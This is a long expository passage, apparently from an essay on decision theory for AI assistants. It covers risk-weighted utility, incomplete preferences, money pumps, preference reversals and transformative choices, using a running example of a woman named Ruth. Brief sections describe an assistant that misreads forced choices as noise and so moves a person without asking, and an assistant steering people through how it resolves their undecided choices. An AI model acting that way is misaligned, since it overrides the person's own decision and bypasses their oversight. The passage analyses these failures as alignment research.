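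This reply creates a difficulty, because the value of a gamble now depends on everything else a person has at stake. Under expected utility, an assistant can calculate the average utility of "Ruth gets the apprenticeship" once and reuse it in later calculations, but under Buchak's rule it must keep track of all the complete futures the apprenticeship might lead to. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise this problem for the Allais example itself, since a million dollars is really a gamble over the lives it might lead to. They found that with realistic uncertainty about those lives, simple risk functions such as p² no longer produce the usual preferences. Buchak answers that other assumptions restore them, for example that a million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely, and also argues that people asked about Allais's lotteries treat the prizes as fixed. That second argument may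 save the example, but an assistant would still face uncertainty about the lives its choices might lead to.

The remaining reply is that people are making mistakes. The philosopher James Joyce suggests that people overvalue losses and that the wording of a choice changes what feels like a loss. Once someone offers you a guaranteed million, ending up with nothing feels like losing it. Buchak accepts that this happens. In Oliver's study, seven of the people with the Allais pattern explained both choices, too few to settle the matter. Two gave reasons that fit Buchak's account, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three mixed them.

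Buchak has better evidence in how people react to argument. People tend to keep their Allais preferences after hearing the case for independence, but they are more willing to correct cyclic preferences. In one of MacCrimmon's experiments, 80 percent judged the reasoning behind the Allais choices more logical than the reasoning against them, though only 50 percent did with a different presentation. People's endorsement is not decisive. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, notes that transitivity is probably false as a description of people's choices but has much in its favour as a demand of rationality, and a defender of independence can take the same line. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with Buchak's main point that rational agents need not maximize expected utility. For an assistant, it matters most that many people stand by these preferences on reflection, so the assistant would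 need a strong argument to overrule them.

### What small gambles reveal about large ones

An assistant could often watch Ruth turn down small bets, but nobody will see her choose between lotteries over whole lives. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that, under expected utility theory, such refusals lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose Ruth would refuse a coin toss that wins her $110 or loses her $100, however rich she was. If her utility for money never curves upwards, a dollar at the top of the $210 range between losing and winning can be worth at most ten elevenths as much to her as a dollar at the bottom. The same holds for each further $210, so a dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth as much to her once she was $21,000 richer.

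Buchak reports that Ruth must then refuse any coin toss that might lose her $1,000, no matter how much she could win. Likewise, someone who always refuses to risk $1,000 for $1,050 must refuse to risk $20,000 for any prize. Hardly anyone has such preferences. An assistant that fitted a utility curve to Ruth's small bets would stop her from taking almost any serious financial risk.

Armendt (2014), in *On Risk and Rationality*, finds the result less troubling for one person's preferences at a single time. The theorem requires refusals across a wide range of wealth, and Ruth has only one level of wealth when she turns down a bet. This weakens the objection to expected utility, but it also means the assistant can infer even less from her refusal about her other choices.

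Buchak's formula avoids the absurd conclusion if Ruth considers each bet separately. With r(p) = p² and every dollar valued equally, the small bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −$47.50, so she refuses it, though she would risk $1,000 for any prize above $3,000. But Buchak advised Jacob to judge a bet together with everything else at stake. Compared with the uncertainties of a whole life, $100 hardly affects which outcomes are the worst, so Ruth's caution about it should almost disappear. Refusals of small bets probably have another cause, such as the loss aversion that Rabin suspected, so they are weak evidence about the risks Ruth would take with her life.

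### Gambling with someone else's only life

Risk matters less when the gambles are small and numerous. If Ruth faced 100 separate coin tosses between 1 and 0, her average result would be close to 0.5. Even with r(p) = p², she would value the whole series at about 0.47 per toss, well above a certain 0.4. An assistant can therefore be nearly neutral about risk in everyday errands, though it cannot average out a choice that Ruth will face only once.

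*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma 2022) compares two medical treatments. The first is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The second has a 10 percent chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. If every year is equally valuable to her, the second treatment is better on average, with an expected loss of 1.8 years. With r(p) = p², the second treatment is as bad as losing 3.42 years for certain, so the first is better. Either choice seems reasonable for a patient to make for herself. Thoma asks which attitude to risk someone else should use when choosing for the patient, and distinguishes three answers: any reasonable attitude, one particular attitude for everybody, or the patient's own.

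An assistance game can build in one of these answers without anyone having chosen it. The assistant maximizes an expected sum of rewards, so it follows Ruth's attitude to risk only if the rewards already reflect it. Boltzmann rationality allows the assistant to estimate utilities from her wavering between options whose outcomes are certain, but those utilities contain no information about risk. If the assistant then averages them over lotteries, it treats Ruth as neutral about risk whether she is or not. Thoma describes the same effect in health economics, where analysts often measure the value of health states without using gambles and then maximize the average.

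Clatterbuck and colleagues offer two models for AI agents. An agent could represent the user and copy the user's attitude to risk, or it could be a tool whose attitude to risk is set or limited by its developers. The case for copying is that it serves the user's welfare, since a gamble that suits a bold user may not be in a cautious user's interest, and that it respects the user's autonomy. Developers have a reason to set limits, because an agent that copies a reckless user could harm other people.

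Thoma argues that the answer depends on what an attitude to risk is. Suppose the assistant picks the second treatment for a cautious patient, and she is lucky and loses nothing. If she values safety for its own sake, the assistant has still taken something from her, because her complete future now includes a gamble with 18 years of her life. The assistant should have counted that against the treatment. If her caution is only her way of pursuing a long life, as Buchak thinks, she got everything she wanted. Thoma compares such an attitude to a shopper's habit of always taking the left-hand one of two equally good lettuces, which nobody else has a duty to follow. But caution may be a deeper part of a person's character than that habit, and people might resent having it overruled.

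How people ordinarily make risky choices for others offers little guidance. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney's meta-analysis, *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, describes earlier findings on whether people are more cautious for others than for themselves as inconsistent. Another meta-analysis, which Thoma cites, found little relation between what people choose for others and what they predict those others would choose.

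When the person's attitude is unknown, Buchak recommends the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Buchak argues that people could reasonably complain that a choice made for them was too bold, but not that it was too cautious within those bounds. Thoma replies that this difference needs a justification, and the size of the possible losses does not supply one. In Ruth's application with B worth 0.4, if the assistant wrongly treats her as cautious, she loses 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If it wrongly treats her as neutral, she loses 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 by her own cautious standard. With B worth 0.3, the losses are 0.2 and 0.05, so wrongly assuming caution is the worse mistake.

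Thoma also reports an objection by the philosopher Hecht. For someone whose life will otherwise fall below a decent minimum, a gamble with low odds may be the only chance of rising above it, and a cautious assistant would reject it. So caution seems defensible as a default for people who already have a good life to lose, but much less so for people who don't.

Knowing a person's attitude to risk may not settle what the assistant should do. Thoma points out that a cautious person might like or tolerate a bolder representative. Ruth might never dare to resign on her own, but still be glad that her assistant had sent the application. The assistant should therefore ask which risks she wants it to take for her, as well as which she would take herself.

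## Futures that a person cannot rank

The boatyard calculations assumed that Ruth preferred A, building boats on the coast, to B, her present job near her father. But she may not prefer either, even after watching full films of both lives and thinking about them for months. Her lack of a preference may not mean that she is indifferent and that her assistant could toss a coin for her. The philosophers Raz and Chang developed the small-improvement argument, which shows why.

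Let A⁺ be the same life on the coast in a cottage with a spare room, where Ruth can draw up plans and her father can stay at weekends. Three things may then be true of her:

1. She prefers neither A nor B.
2. She prefers A⁺ to A.
3. She does not prefer A⁺ to B.

If she were indifferent between A and B, anything she preferred to A would also have to be preferable to B. She prefers A⁺ to A but not to B, so she is not indifferent. Her ordering does not rank A against B. By contrast, someone who is indifferent between two five-pound notes would prefer either note plus a penny to the other note alone.

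She notices the spare room when she compares A⁺ with A, and she has a firm view about it, which counts against the objection that the room is too small for her to notice in such a large decision. A better objection is that she does prefer one of the two lives but has not found out which.

### Ties, gaps and doubts

A person may be unable to choose between two futures for any of several reasons, and the spare room example helps distinguish only some of them.

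| Ruth's situation | Does she have a preference to discover? | Does the spare room settle the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | No, A and B tie | Yes |
| Ignorance of her own preference | Yes | Usually not |
| Vagueness | No definite one | Not definitely |
| Parity | No, though A and B are comparable | No |
| Strict incomparability | No | No |

Ignorance is the explanation that suits Russell's comparison with durian, and it also fits the small-improvement pattern. Someone who can't tell which of two distant hills is higher still can't tell after a metre of earth is added to one. Chang answers that in some comparisons the person already knows everything relevant. Someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may prefer neither, even when the coffee gets slightly better. That is convincing for drinks but less so for whole lives, because Ruth could still be wrong or unsure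 about her own attitude to the two lives after the films removed her ignorance about them.

Another possibility is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. For some men, it seems neither true nor false that they are bald. Broome has argued that many apparent gaps in rankings are borderline cases like these. On this view, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that Ruth prefers A.

Chang proposes parity, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems the better creative artist, and a slightly improved Mozart would not clearly beat Michelangelo, so they are not equal. A very bad painter is plainly worse than Mozart, and so comparable to him, but could be improved in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang argues that no tiny step could turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable,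 and therefore on a par. Critics doubt this because many tiny steps can add up to a change that no single step makes, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time.

The usual formal definition of incomparable futures covers both parity and strict incomparability, but the difference could matter to an assistant. Chang thinks that people facing options on a par can commit to one and so give themselves a new reason. If this is right, an assistant that asks Ruth which life she wants is inviting her to make a decision rather than report one.

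Even a realistic choice can involve futures that a person cannot rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom.

### When every utility must agree

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann asked what remains of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without completeness. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok gave the theory a general form in 2004, in which a set of utility functions takes the place of a single one. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, state the rule for two lotteries L and M as

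L ≿ M exactly when E[u(L)] ≥ E[u(M)] for every u in the set U

If some utilities in U give L a higher expected value and others give M a higher one, the person cannot rank the two lotteries. If U contains only one utility, the rule is ordinary expected utility and the person can rank every pair of lotteries. The person is indifferent only if every utility gives both lotteries the same expected value, which will rarely happen when U contains many utilities.

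Suppose two utility functions represent Ruth's preferences. Both include everything she cares about, but one gives most weight to her craft and the other to her family.

| Future | Craft-weighted utility | Family-weighted utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (coast) | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| A⁺ (coast with spare room) | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| B (near her father) | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| C (office job in the capital) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

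Both utilities rank A⁺ above A, so she prefers it. They order A and B differently, and also A⁺ and B, so she can rank neither pair. This is the small-improvement pattern. Both utilities also rank C last, so she can still identify a bad future even though she cannot rank some of the better ones against each other. This supports Russell's weaker claim that people can at least recognize a catastrophe.

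An assistant might assume that Ruth has one true utility and give each of the two candidates a probability of 0.5. On average, A⁺ then scores 7, while A and B both score 6. The assistant therefore acts as if Ruth were indifferent between A and B, and it picks A⁺ over B because of the spare room, even though she has not settled that question herself.

The averages also depend on the arbitrary scale of each utility. Doubling every family-weighted value leaves Ruth's ordering unchanged, but A⁺ now averages 8.5 and B averages 10.5, so the assistant would send her home to her father. An assistant that is unsure which utility is hers needs further evidence about how to put the two on a common scale, but one that requires both utilities to agree doesn't need a common scale.

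A gap also changes the value of waiting. Suppose that delaying the decision for a year lowers both of Ruth's utilities by 1, whatever she then chooses. If one of the two is her true utility and she learns which during the year, she will choose A⁺ or B accordingly, and the expected value is (10 + 8)/2 = 9, compared with 7 from choosing A⁺ today. If the gap is permanent, she learns nothing by waiting. She ends up with A⁺ at (10, 2) or B at (2, 8), and both utilities would have been higher if she had chosen the same life a year earlier.

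An assistant may be unsure about the preferences of a person whose ranking has gaps. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) notes that a modeller may need an incomplete model because the available information is too limited for a precise one. So an unanswered comparison in the assistant's records could reflect a gap in Ruth's ordering or a gap in what the assistant knows about her. The assistant should distinguish the two, for example by assigning probabilities to different sets of utilities she might have.

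Simpler representations can lose information needed to reproduce a person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several that allow gaps in a ranking, including lists of separate scores and utilities given as intervals. As intervals, A runs from 2 to 10, A⁺ from 3 to 11 and B from 3 to 9. If one future counts as better only when its whole interval lies above the other's, A⁺ and A cannot be ranked. If it counts as better when at least one end of its interval is higher and neither is lower, A⁺ beats B. Neither rule reproduces Ruth's preferences, because an interval does not record which utility function each number came from.

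### What people do when they may decline to rank

Most experiments on choice require people to pick an option, so they cannot directly show when someone cannot rank the options. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, let participants either choose between two urns or have a fair random device pick one for them. One urn held a known mix of red and black balls and the other an unknown mix, and drawing a ball of the participant's chosen colour paid €15. Participants made this decision 21 times as the known urn went from all red to all black in steps of five balls.

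Someone with a single estimate for the unknown urn should be indifferent at one mix at most, and so choose the random device no more than once. But someone who can only narrow its chance of winning to between 33 and 47 percent can't rank the two options when the known chance is 35, 40 or 45 percent. Of the 35 participants in the main analysis, 48 percent chose the device at least twice. Only 10 percent did when a guaranteed €7.50 replaced the unknown urn. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because it would have appeared in both versions.

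Participants may have chosen the random device for reasons other than incomplete preferences. It was labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns", and some people may simply like to randomize. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added a test that separates a taste for randomizing from incomplete preferences. Of the participants with the unusual pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked randomizing, and the rest fitted both explanations. Perhaps a quarter of all participants therefore showed clear signs of incomplete preferences. The two explanations may also overlap, since *Difficult Decisions* reports that signs of incomplete preferences tend to go with deliberate randomization.

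Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 participants more directly, having them compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. The researchers used the answers to predict what each person would choose in another pair, and paid out the predicted choice. They left every "don't know" out of the prediction, so participants had a reason to report a preference if they had one and not to make one up.

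Of these participants, 39 percent declined at least once, but they did so rarely, an average of 3.3 times in 50 comparisons. Such gaps made up about 3 percent of all comparisons. Participants also seem to have understood the difference between a gap and a tie. When a gamble appeared against itself, 93 percent called the two equal and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know.

Better forecasts would probably not close most of the gaps. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probabilities, 37 percent still declined at least once, so the difficulty lay mainly in what people wanted rather than what they believed. Gaps also occurred between less similar gambles than ties did. With one of the two reference gambles, the average distance between the payoffs was 9.20 for gaps and 5.96 for ties. A life on the coast and a life near one's father differ in far more ways than two small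 bets, so gaps are likely to be more common between such lives, though no experiment has measured how much more.

Other findings suggest that people's rankings have fewer gaps. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from menus of gift cards. For 100 of them, a complete ordering with ties explained at least 70 percent of the choices, and most of those orderings contained at least one tie. Some apparent gaps in ordinary life are probably ties too. But the method assumes complete preferences when it interprets a choice of several items, so some of these ties could have been gaps.

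Forcing people to choose makes them less consistent. Nielsen and Rigotti gave the same people the same gambles with and without the options of a tie or a "don't know". Violations of transitivity rose from 1.7 percent, counting only strict preferences, to 4.0 percent when people had to choose. People also reversed 14 percent of the strict preferences they had stated when they were free to decline. If every reversal means that the person could not rank the two gambles, 98 percent of participants had incomplete preferences. That figure is doubtful, because one careless answer among dozens is enough to put a person in this group.

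In *Choice, Deferral and Consistency* (2020), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues found a similar effect with real goods. People who could pay a small amount to defer a choice were generally more consistent in the choices they did make than people who had to choose. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, the goods were headsets, and 35 percent of participants used the option to defer.

Sets of utilities allow gaps but no cycles, so they cannot fully explain the data in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), which found both. According to the paper's review of the theory, nobody has yet tested a model of choice under uncertainty that allows both. Gaps are also hard to detect from everyday behaviour. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (2025), Ribeiro and Daniel Cajueiro show that testing whether choices fit an incomplete ordering becomes computationally hard when the observer cannot decide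 which options people choose from. An assistant that can ask Ruth its own questions is therefore better placed to detect gaps than one that only watches her.

### How forced choices mislead an assistant

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon examine what happens when an assistant learns from such forced choices. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a person with two utilities who must choose anyway blends them, giving weight w to one and 1 − w to the other. The weight varies a little from one occasion to the next. If its average is t and a large number s measures how steady it is, the probability of choosing X over Y is approximately

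Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ), with τ² = t(1 − t)/s

Here d₁ and d₂ are the advantages of X over Y on the two utilities, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability. The numerator is the average advantage of X. The denominator measures how much the utilities disagree, so choices vary most when the trade-off is sharpest.

If t = 0.5 and s = 25, then τ = 0.1. When Ruth compares A⁺ with B, the advantages are 8 and −6, so the probability that she chooses A⁺ is Φ(1/1.4), or about 76 percent. She would choose her father on roughly one day in four. When she compares A⁺ with A, both advantages are 1, so she chooses A⁺ every time, whatever the weights.

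The average advantage of A⁺ is 1 in both comparisons, so Boltzmann rationality with a fixed β predicts the same error rate for both and can't fit her choices. Failing to notice small differences can't explain them either, since she never misses the spare room. She has made no mistakes, because neither choice goes against a preference of hers, but the assistant sees her keep changing her mind and concludes that she makes mistakes.

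This mistake affects whether the assistant defers to her. Suppose the assistant is certain that her utility is the average, with 7 for A⁺ and 6 for B, and it can either arrange the move to the coast or propose it and let her decide. Acting at once is worth 7. It calculates that asking is worth 0.76 × 7 + 0.24 × 6 = 6.76, so it arranges the move without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant with no uncertainty about the person's utility will never find it best to defer to someone whose choices look noisy in this way. An uncertain assistant may still defer, as in the off-switch game.

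Their remedy is to let people say that they cannot rank two options, and to give the assistant a list of utilities instead of a single number. In their version of the game, the person keeps the present arrangement unless a proposal is better. The assistant then has no better option than deferring to a person who makes no errors.

This is a weaker guarantee than in the original off-switch game, where deferring was at least as good as every alternative. If B is Ruth's present arrangement, deferring leaves her with (3, 9) and moving her to the coast gives (11, 3), and neither option beats the other. An assistant that is allowed to pick any unbeaten option could still move her without asking, so it needs a further rule for options that Ruth cannot rank.

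Benavoli and colleagues also criticize the way developers collect preference data for language models. They call the procedure "flawed from the start" because people usually have to pick one of two answers even when they cannot compare them. How much harm this does probably depends on the question. In Nielsen and Rigotti's simple gambles, gaps in people's rankings were so rare that the researchers expect forced choice to work fairly well. People may be able to compare two cake recipes as easily as two gambles, but they would probably find it harder to compare two pieces of advice about leaving home for the coast.

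Learning more than one utility is feasible, at least on a small scale. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a chooser with two hidden utilities who could keep more than one option from each set. Of any two options, the chooser kept only one if it scored higher on both utilities, and kept both if each scored higher on one. From 100 such choices among 60 options, their method recovered how each utility orders the options. The result gives no basis for averaging the two utilities, but the assistant can tell where they agree without doing so.

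### Whether gaps make a person exploitable

The main argument that rational people must have complete preferences is a money pump. Suppose Ruth has signed the lease on the cottage with the spare room, so she is heading for A⁺. Someone offers her B instead. She does not prefer A⁺ to B, so the exchange is consistent with her preferences, and she cancels the lease. Then someone offers her A, which is the coast again but in a cottage without the spare room. She does not prefer B to A either, and she accepts. She has ended up with A, which is worse than A⁺ according to both her utilities.

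The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave the most extensive version of this argument in 2022. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Gustafsson then uses completeness to argue for transitivity, continuity and independence. A good reply to the argument for completeness would therefore weaken the case for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

One reply is that Ruth's preferences allow both exchanges but require neither. A person with cyclic preferences is worse off in this respect, because they prefer each exchange to keeping what they have. Still, a rational person should probably have some protection against a series of permitted exchanges that leads to a guaranteed loss.

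According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen offer that protection with a rule against accepting any option worse than one you have already turned down. After Ruth gives up A⁺ for B, the rule forbids her to accept A, because A is worse than A⁺. She could still accept A⁺ if someone offered it again. Petersen has formalized the rule and shown that it protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

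Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that a choice should depend only on what lies ahead, which the rule violates. When Ruth is deciding whether to exchange B for A, she faces the same two futures as a neighbour who never had the better cottage, yet the rule forbids the exchange to her and permits it to the neighbour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the replies give strong reasons to doubt the principle. It does seem odd to demand that Ruth ignore her past decisions when remembering them would prevent a loss.

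The drawback of this rule is that once Ruth has turned down A⁺, she must act as if she preferred B to A, although she still cannot rank them. The more offers she refuses, the more she behaves like someone with a complete ranking, and that ranking depends partly on the order in which the offers arrived. This does not make her irrational, but an assistant that met her after many refusals could mistake the effects of an old refusal for a preference.

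Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that many decision theorists do not think rationality requires complete preferences, only preferences that could be extended to a complete and coherent ordering. Ruth meets this requirement, since either of her utilities provides such an ordering. But the requirement does not determine which ordering her assistant should use.

### What an assistant could do at a gap

The obvious policy for a choice as large as Ruth's is to ask her. The assistant should let her answer that she cannot rank the two lives, and it could then ask whether the spare room would decide it. If it would, A and B were probably close to a tie. If not, either her ranking has a gap or she does not yet know her preference, and the assistant could ask what she would still like to find out. A month in a rented room by the sea might teach her something that more thinking would not. But asking about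 everything would be tiresome, and in some cases no preference exists until the question creates one.

For smaller matters, the assistant could choose any undominated option, meaning one that no other option beats on every utility. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, which accepts only options that come first on at least one utility. Suppose Ruth could repair boats part-time in her father's town, with utilities of 8 and 7. The looser rule allows this future because no other future beats it on both utilities. The stricter rule excludes it because A⁺ is best for her craft and B is best for her family, even though the part-time future has a higher average utility, 7.5, than either of them.

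Adding blends of the two utilities to the set would bring the compromise back, because it ranks first under the blend that weights them equally. The blends would not change any of Ruth's preferences, since whenever both utilities rank two futures the same way, every blend does too. The stricter rule therefore depends on a detail of the model that has nothing to do with her. The looser rule avoids this problem and seems safer.

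An assistant that repeatedly uses the looser rule needs to remember its past choices, or it may take Ruth through the money pump by itself. A machine can easily follow Thornley's and Petersen's rule because it can keep a list of everything it has turned down on her behalf.

The rule also allows the assistant to steer people. An assistant that always resolves gaps in favour of the option that is easiest to arrange will push people towards certain lives without ever going against a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that promote particular careers or forms of society before people have formed a view of them. Tossing a coin would remove the bias and might be acceptable for choosing a restaurant. But Ruth would probably want to choose between the coast and her father herself, even if her choice were as arbitrary as a coin toss.

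Keeping options open makes sense if the gap in Ruth's ranking may close. The assistant could ask the boatyard to hold the place for a few months, or find a tenant for her flat so she does not have to sell it. This is worthwhile if she does not know her own preference or has not formed one yet. If the gap is permanent, every month of delay leaves her worse off by both utilities. She may not know which is true, so a delay should have an end date and a purpose, such as the month by the sea. The boatyard's deadline may also come first, and missing it would give her B without anyone having chosen it.

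## Preferences that do not exist until they are formed

A month by the sea would help Ruth find out which life she prefers, if she already has a preference. She may not yet have one about most of the futures open to her. Many psychologists think that people often form their preferences when someone asks, or in the course of living, instead of recalling ones they already have. If so, an assistant that asks Ruth what she prefers helps create the preference it then records.

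Russell's account allows for two kinds of uncertainty about one's own preferences. A person may not know a relevant fact, as in the durian example, or may be unable to work out the consequences, as when a Go player can't calculate far enough ahead to tell which of two positions is better. In both cases an answer exists, and Russell thinks the choice between the two films has one too, "based on who you are now". The objection is that who Ruth is now may not determine which film she prefers.

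### When choosing and pricing disagree

The best-known evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), in which 173 students chose between pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it, though no money changed hands.

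If one ranking lay behind both answers, the bet a student chose should also have had the higher price. Across six pairs, the answers fell out like this:

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they usually put a higher price on the long shot, and 127 of the 173 always did. They rated their preference for the safe bet as fairly strong whether or not they later reversed it, with averages of 3.10 when they did and 3.06 when they did not, on a scale from 1 (slight preference) to 4 (very strong).

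Careless slips cannot explain the pattern either. Suppose each answer comes from a single true preference, which favours the safe bet with probability p, and students sometimes misreport it at random. The four percentages then determine p(1 − p):

(0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / (0.544 − 0.456) ≈ 0.29

No probability satisfies this, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25.

Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two. To name a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough when a win is unlikely. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible win affected only prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only choices.

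The effect also appeared when students played for real money. Fourteen gave each answer three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, before playing the bets. Eleven still reversed at least one preference. In an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, one student chose the safer bet three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the bet he had rejected at 500, 650 and 550. A trader could sell him the rejected bet for 550, swap it for the one he preferred and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer and with neither bet. Of the eleven students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about a trade like this, and two refused to change anything. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

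The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted under their controls. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced most reversals to overpricing of the long shot, and only about a tenth to cyclic preferences. Russell could therefore reply that the students may have had a settled ranking all along, which their choices revealed and their prices distorted.

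A 2003 experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec supports a more mixed view. Students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of several products, and then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball. People may therefore have a stable order for some goods but invent how much they value each one, and an assistance game needs both. Later replications, however, have often found much weaker effects of such arbitrary numbers.

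### From bets to lives

These experiments provide little evidence about choices between a good life and a terrible one. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched their bets closely in average value, so that the method of answering could change which bet people favored. Ruth's devotion to her father probably does not depend on whether someone asks her to choose or to name a price.

In other respects, preferences about lives look more vulnerable to reversals than preferences about bets. A life has far more features than a bet's two payoffs and two probabilities, and no common unit for comparing them. Economists have also found that reversals become rarer when people trade the same bets repeatedly in a market and see the results, but nobody can repeat a life to correct a first impression. Ruth probably has firm preferences where her commitments are strong, and forms them on the spot where those commitments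 conflict or where she has no experience. No experiment has measured how much of a whole life falls into each group.

### Lives that change the person choosing

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot form some preferences in the ordinary way until after they have chosen. People can learn some things only by experiencing them, such as the taste of durian. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, can also change what a person cares about. Paul imagines someone with a chance to become a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, but no human can know what it is like, and anyone who accepts will judge the result with a vampire's tastes. The person therefore cannot choose by imagining how each life would feel. Paul suggests choosing instead based on whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like.

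Russell's films would let Ruth experience the new life before choosing, but they do not seem to solve this problem. If thirty years of boatbuilding would change what she cares about, a faithful virtual experience of those years should change her too, and she would then be judging as the boatbuilder she had become. A film that left her unchanged would not have shown her what the life is like for the person living it.

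The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that people can treat their future utilities as one more thing they are uncertain about. Suppose Ruth reads a survey of people like her who took up boatbuilding. It leads her to think that she has a 60 percent chance of coming to value that life at 9 and a 40 percent chance of valuing it at 3. Her present life is worth 6 to her. The expected utility of moving is

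0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6

so she should move, although she cannot imagine the life in advance. Paul objects that Ruth would then be living by statistics about strangers instead of her own view of what matters. That seems too harsh, since patients sensibly use such statistics when they choose a treatment. But the figure of 6.6 is a forecast of utilities Ruth would acquire, and a different survey would change it. So Pettigrew's method gives an assistant a way to advise her without showing that she preferred either life beforehand. It also leaves open how much weight her later preferences should have against her present ones, which is a separate problem.

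Many people acquire new values gradually, through their own effort. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) gives the example of a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate music that she does not yet enjoy. She has some idea that the music is worth loving, but knows that her idea is inadequate. Ruth might take evening classes in woodwork for a similar reason and reward herself with cake for staying to the end. An assistant that learned only from her behaviour could conclude that she likes cake and dislikes woodwork, and offer to order cake for her so that she can skip the class.

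Russell argues that wanting one's preferences to change in a particular direction often amounts to having the new preference already. If Harriet, the person in his examples, says she wishes she wanted less cake, she already prefers a future in which she eats less of it but doesn't yet act on that preference. This describes a dieter well, but it fits Ruth less well because she can't yet see what skilled boatbuilders see in their work. She can already rank "Ruth comes to love the craft" above "Ruth gives up", but she can't yet compare the different lives that someone who loved the craft would care about.

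### Learning a preference, changing one and forming one

Russell distinguishes a preference update from a preference change. In an update, a person learns more about preferences they already have but were uncertain about, as when Harriet tries durian and finds it sublime. In a change, something other than evidence about the person's old preferences gives them different ones. Russell's extreme examples are drugs and brain surgery.

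Suppose Ruth has never considered whether she would rather build boats alone or in a crew. Her assistant asks, and after some thought she says "alone". Her answer is not a change of preference, because she had no earlier preference to replace. It is an update only if the preference somehow existed before the question. Russell says that an update can "add definiteness" to weak and provisional preferences, but Ruth did not have even a weak one.

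A defender of the ranking could say that Ruth was already disposed to answer "alone", just as sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in water. Perhaps any fair way of thinking about the question would have led her to that answer, and then an assistant would do no harm by treating it as an update. But suppose that a day with a solitary boatbuilder would have led her to say "alone", a day at a busy yard would have led her to say "in a crew", and neither day would have misled her. Then her present psychology does not determine the answer. The betting experiments suggest that people can be in this position even about simple things, because choosing and pricing are both reasonable ways to evaluate a bet.

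Forming a first preference is therefore sometimes a third kind of event. Russell's own account of childhood seems to require it. He suggests in *If We Succeed* that children acquire some of their preferences by absorbing the ones that explain how people around them behave. A baby has no preference about careers yet, so those people cannot be revealing or changing one.

### Helping someone who is still learning

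Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, dropped the usual assumption that the person knows the objective from the start. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which someone repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and learns how good each one is only by trying it. In the assistive version, each round goes as follows:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the rewards so far.
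2. The assistant sees the suggestion and pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the assistant pulled and receives the reward, which the assistant never observes.

The assistant tries to keep regret low, where regret is the total reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. If the person already knows what they like and only makes occasional mistakes, the assistant can pull whichever arm they have suggested most often, and the expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. If the person is still learning, no strategy can guarantee such a limit, and even the best strategies have regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

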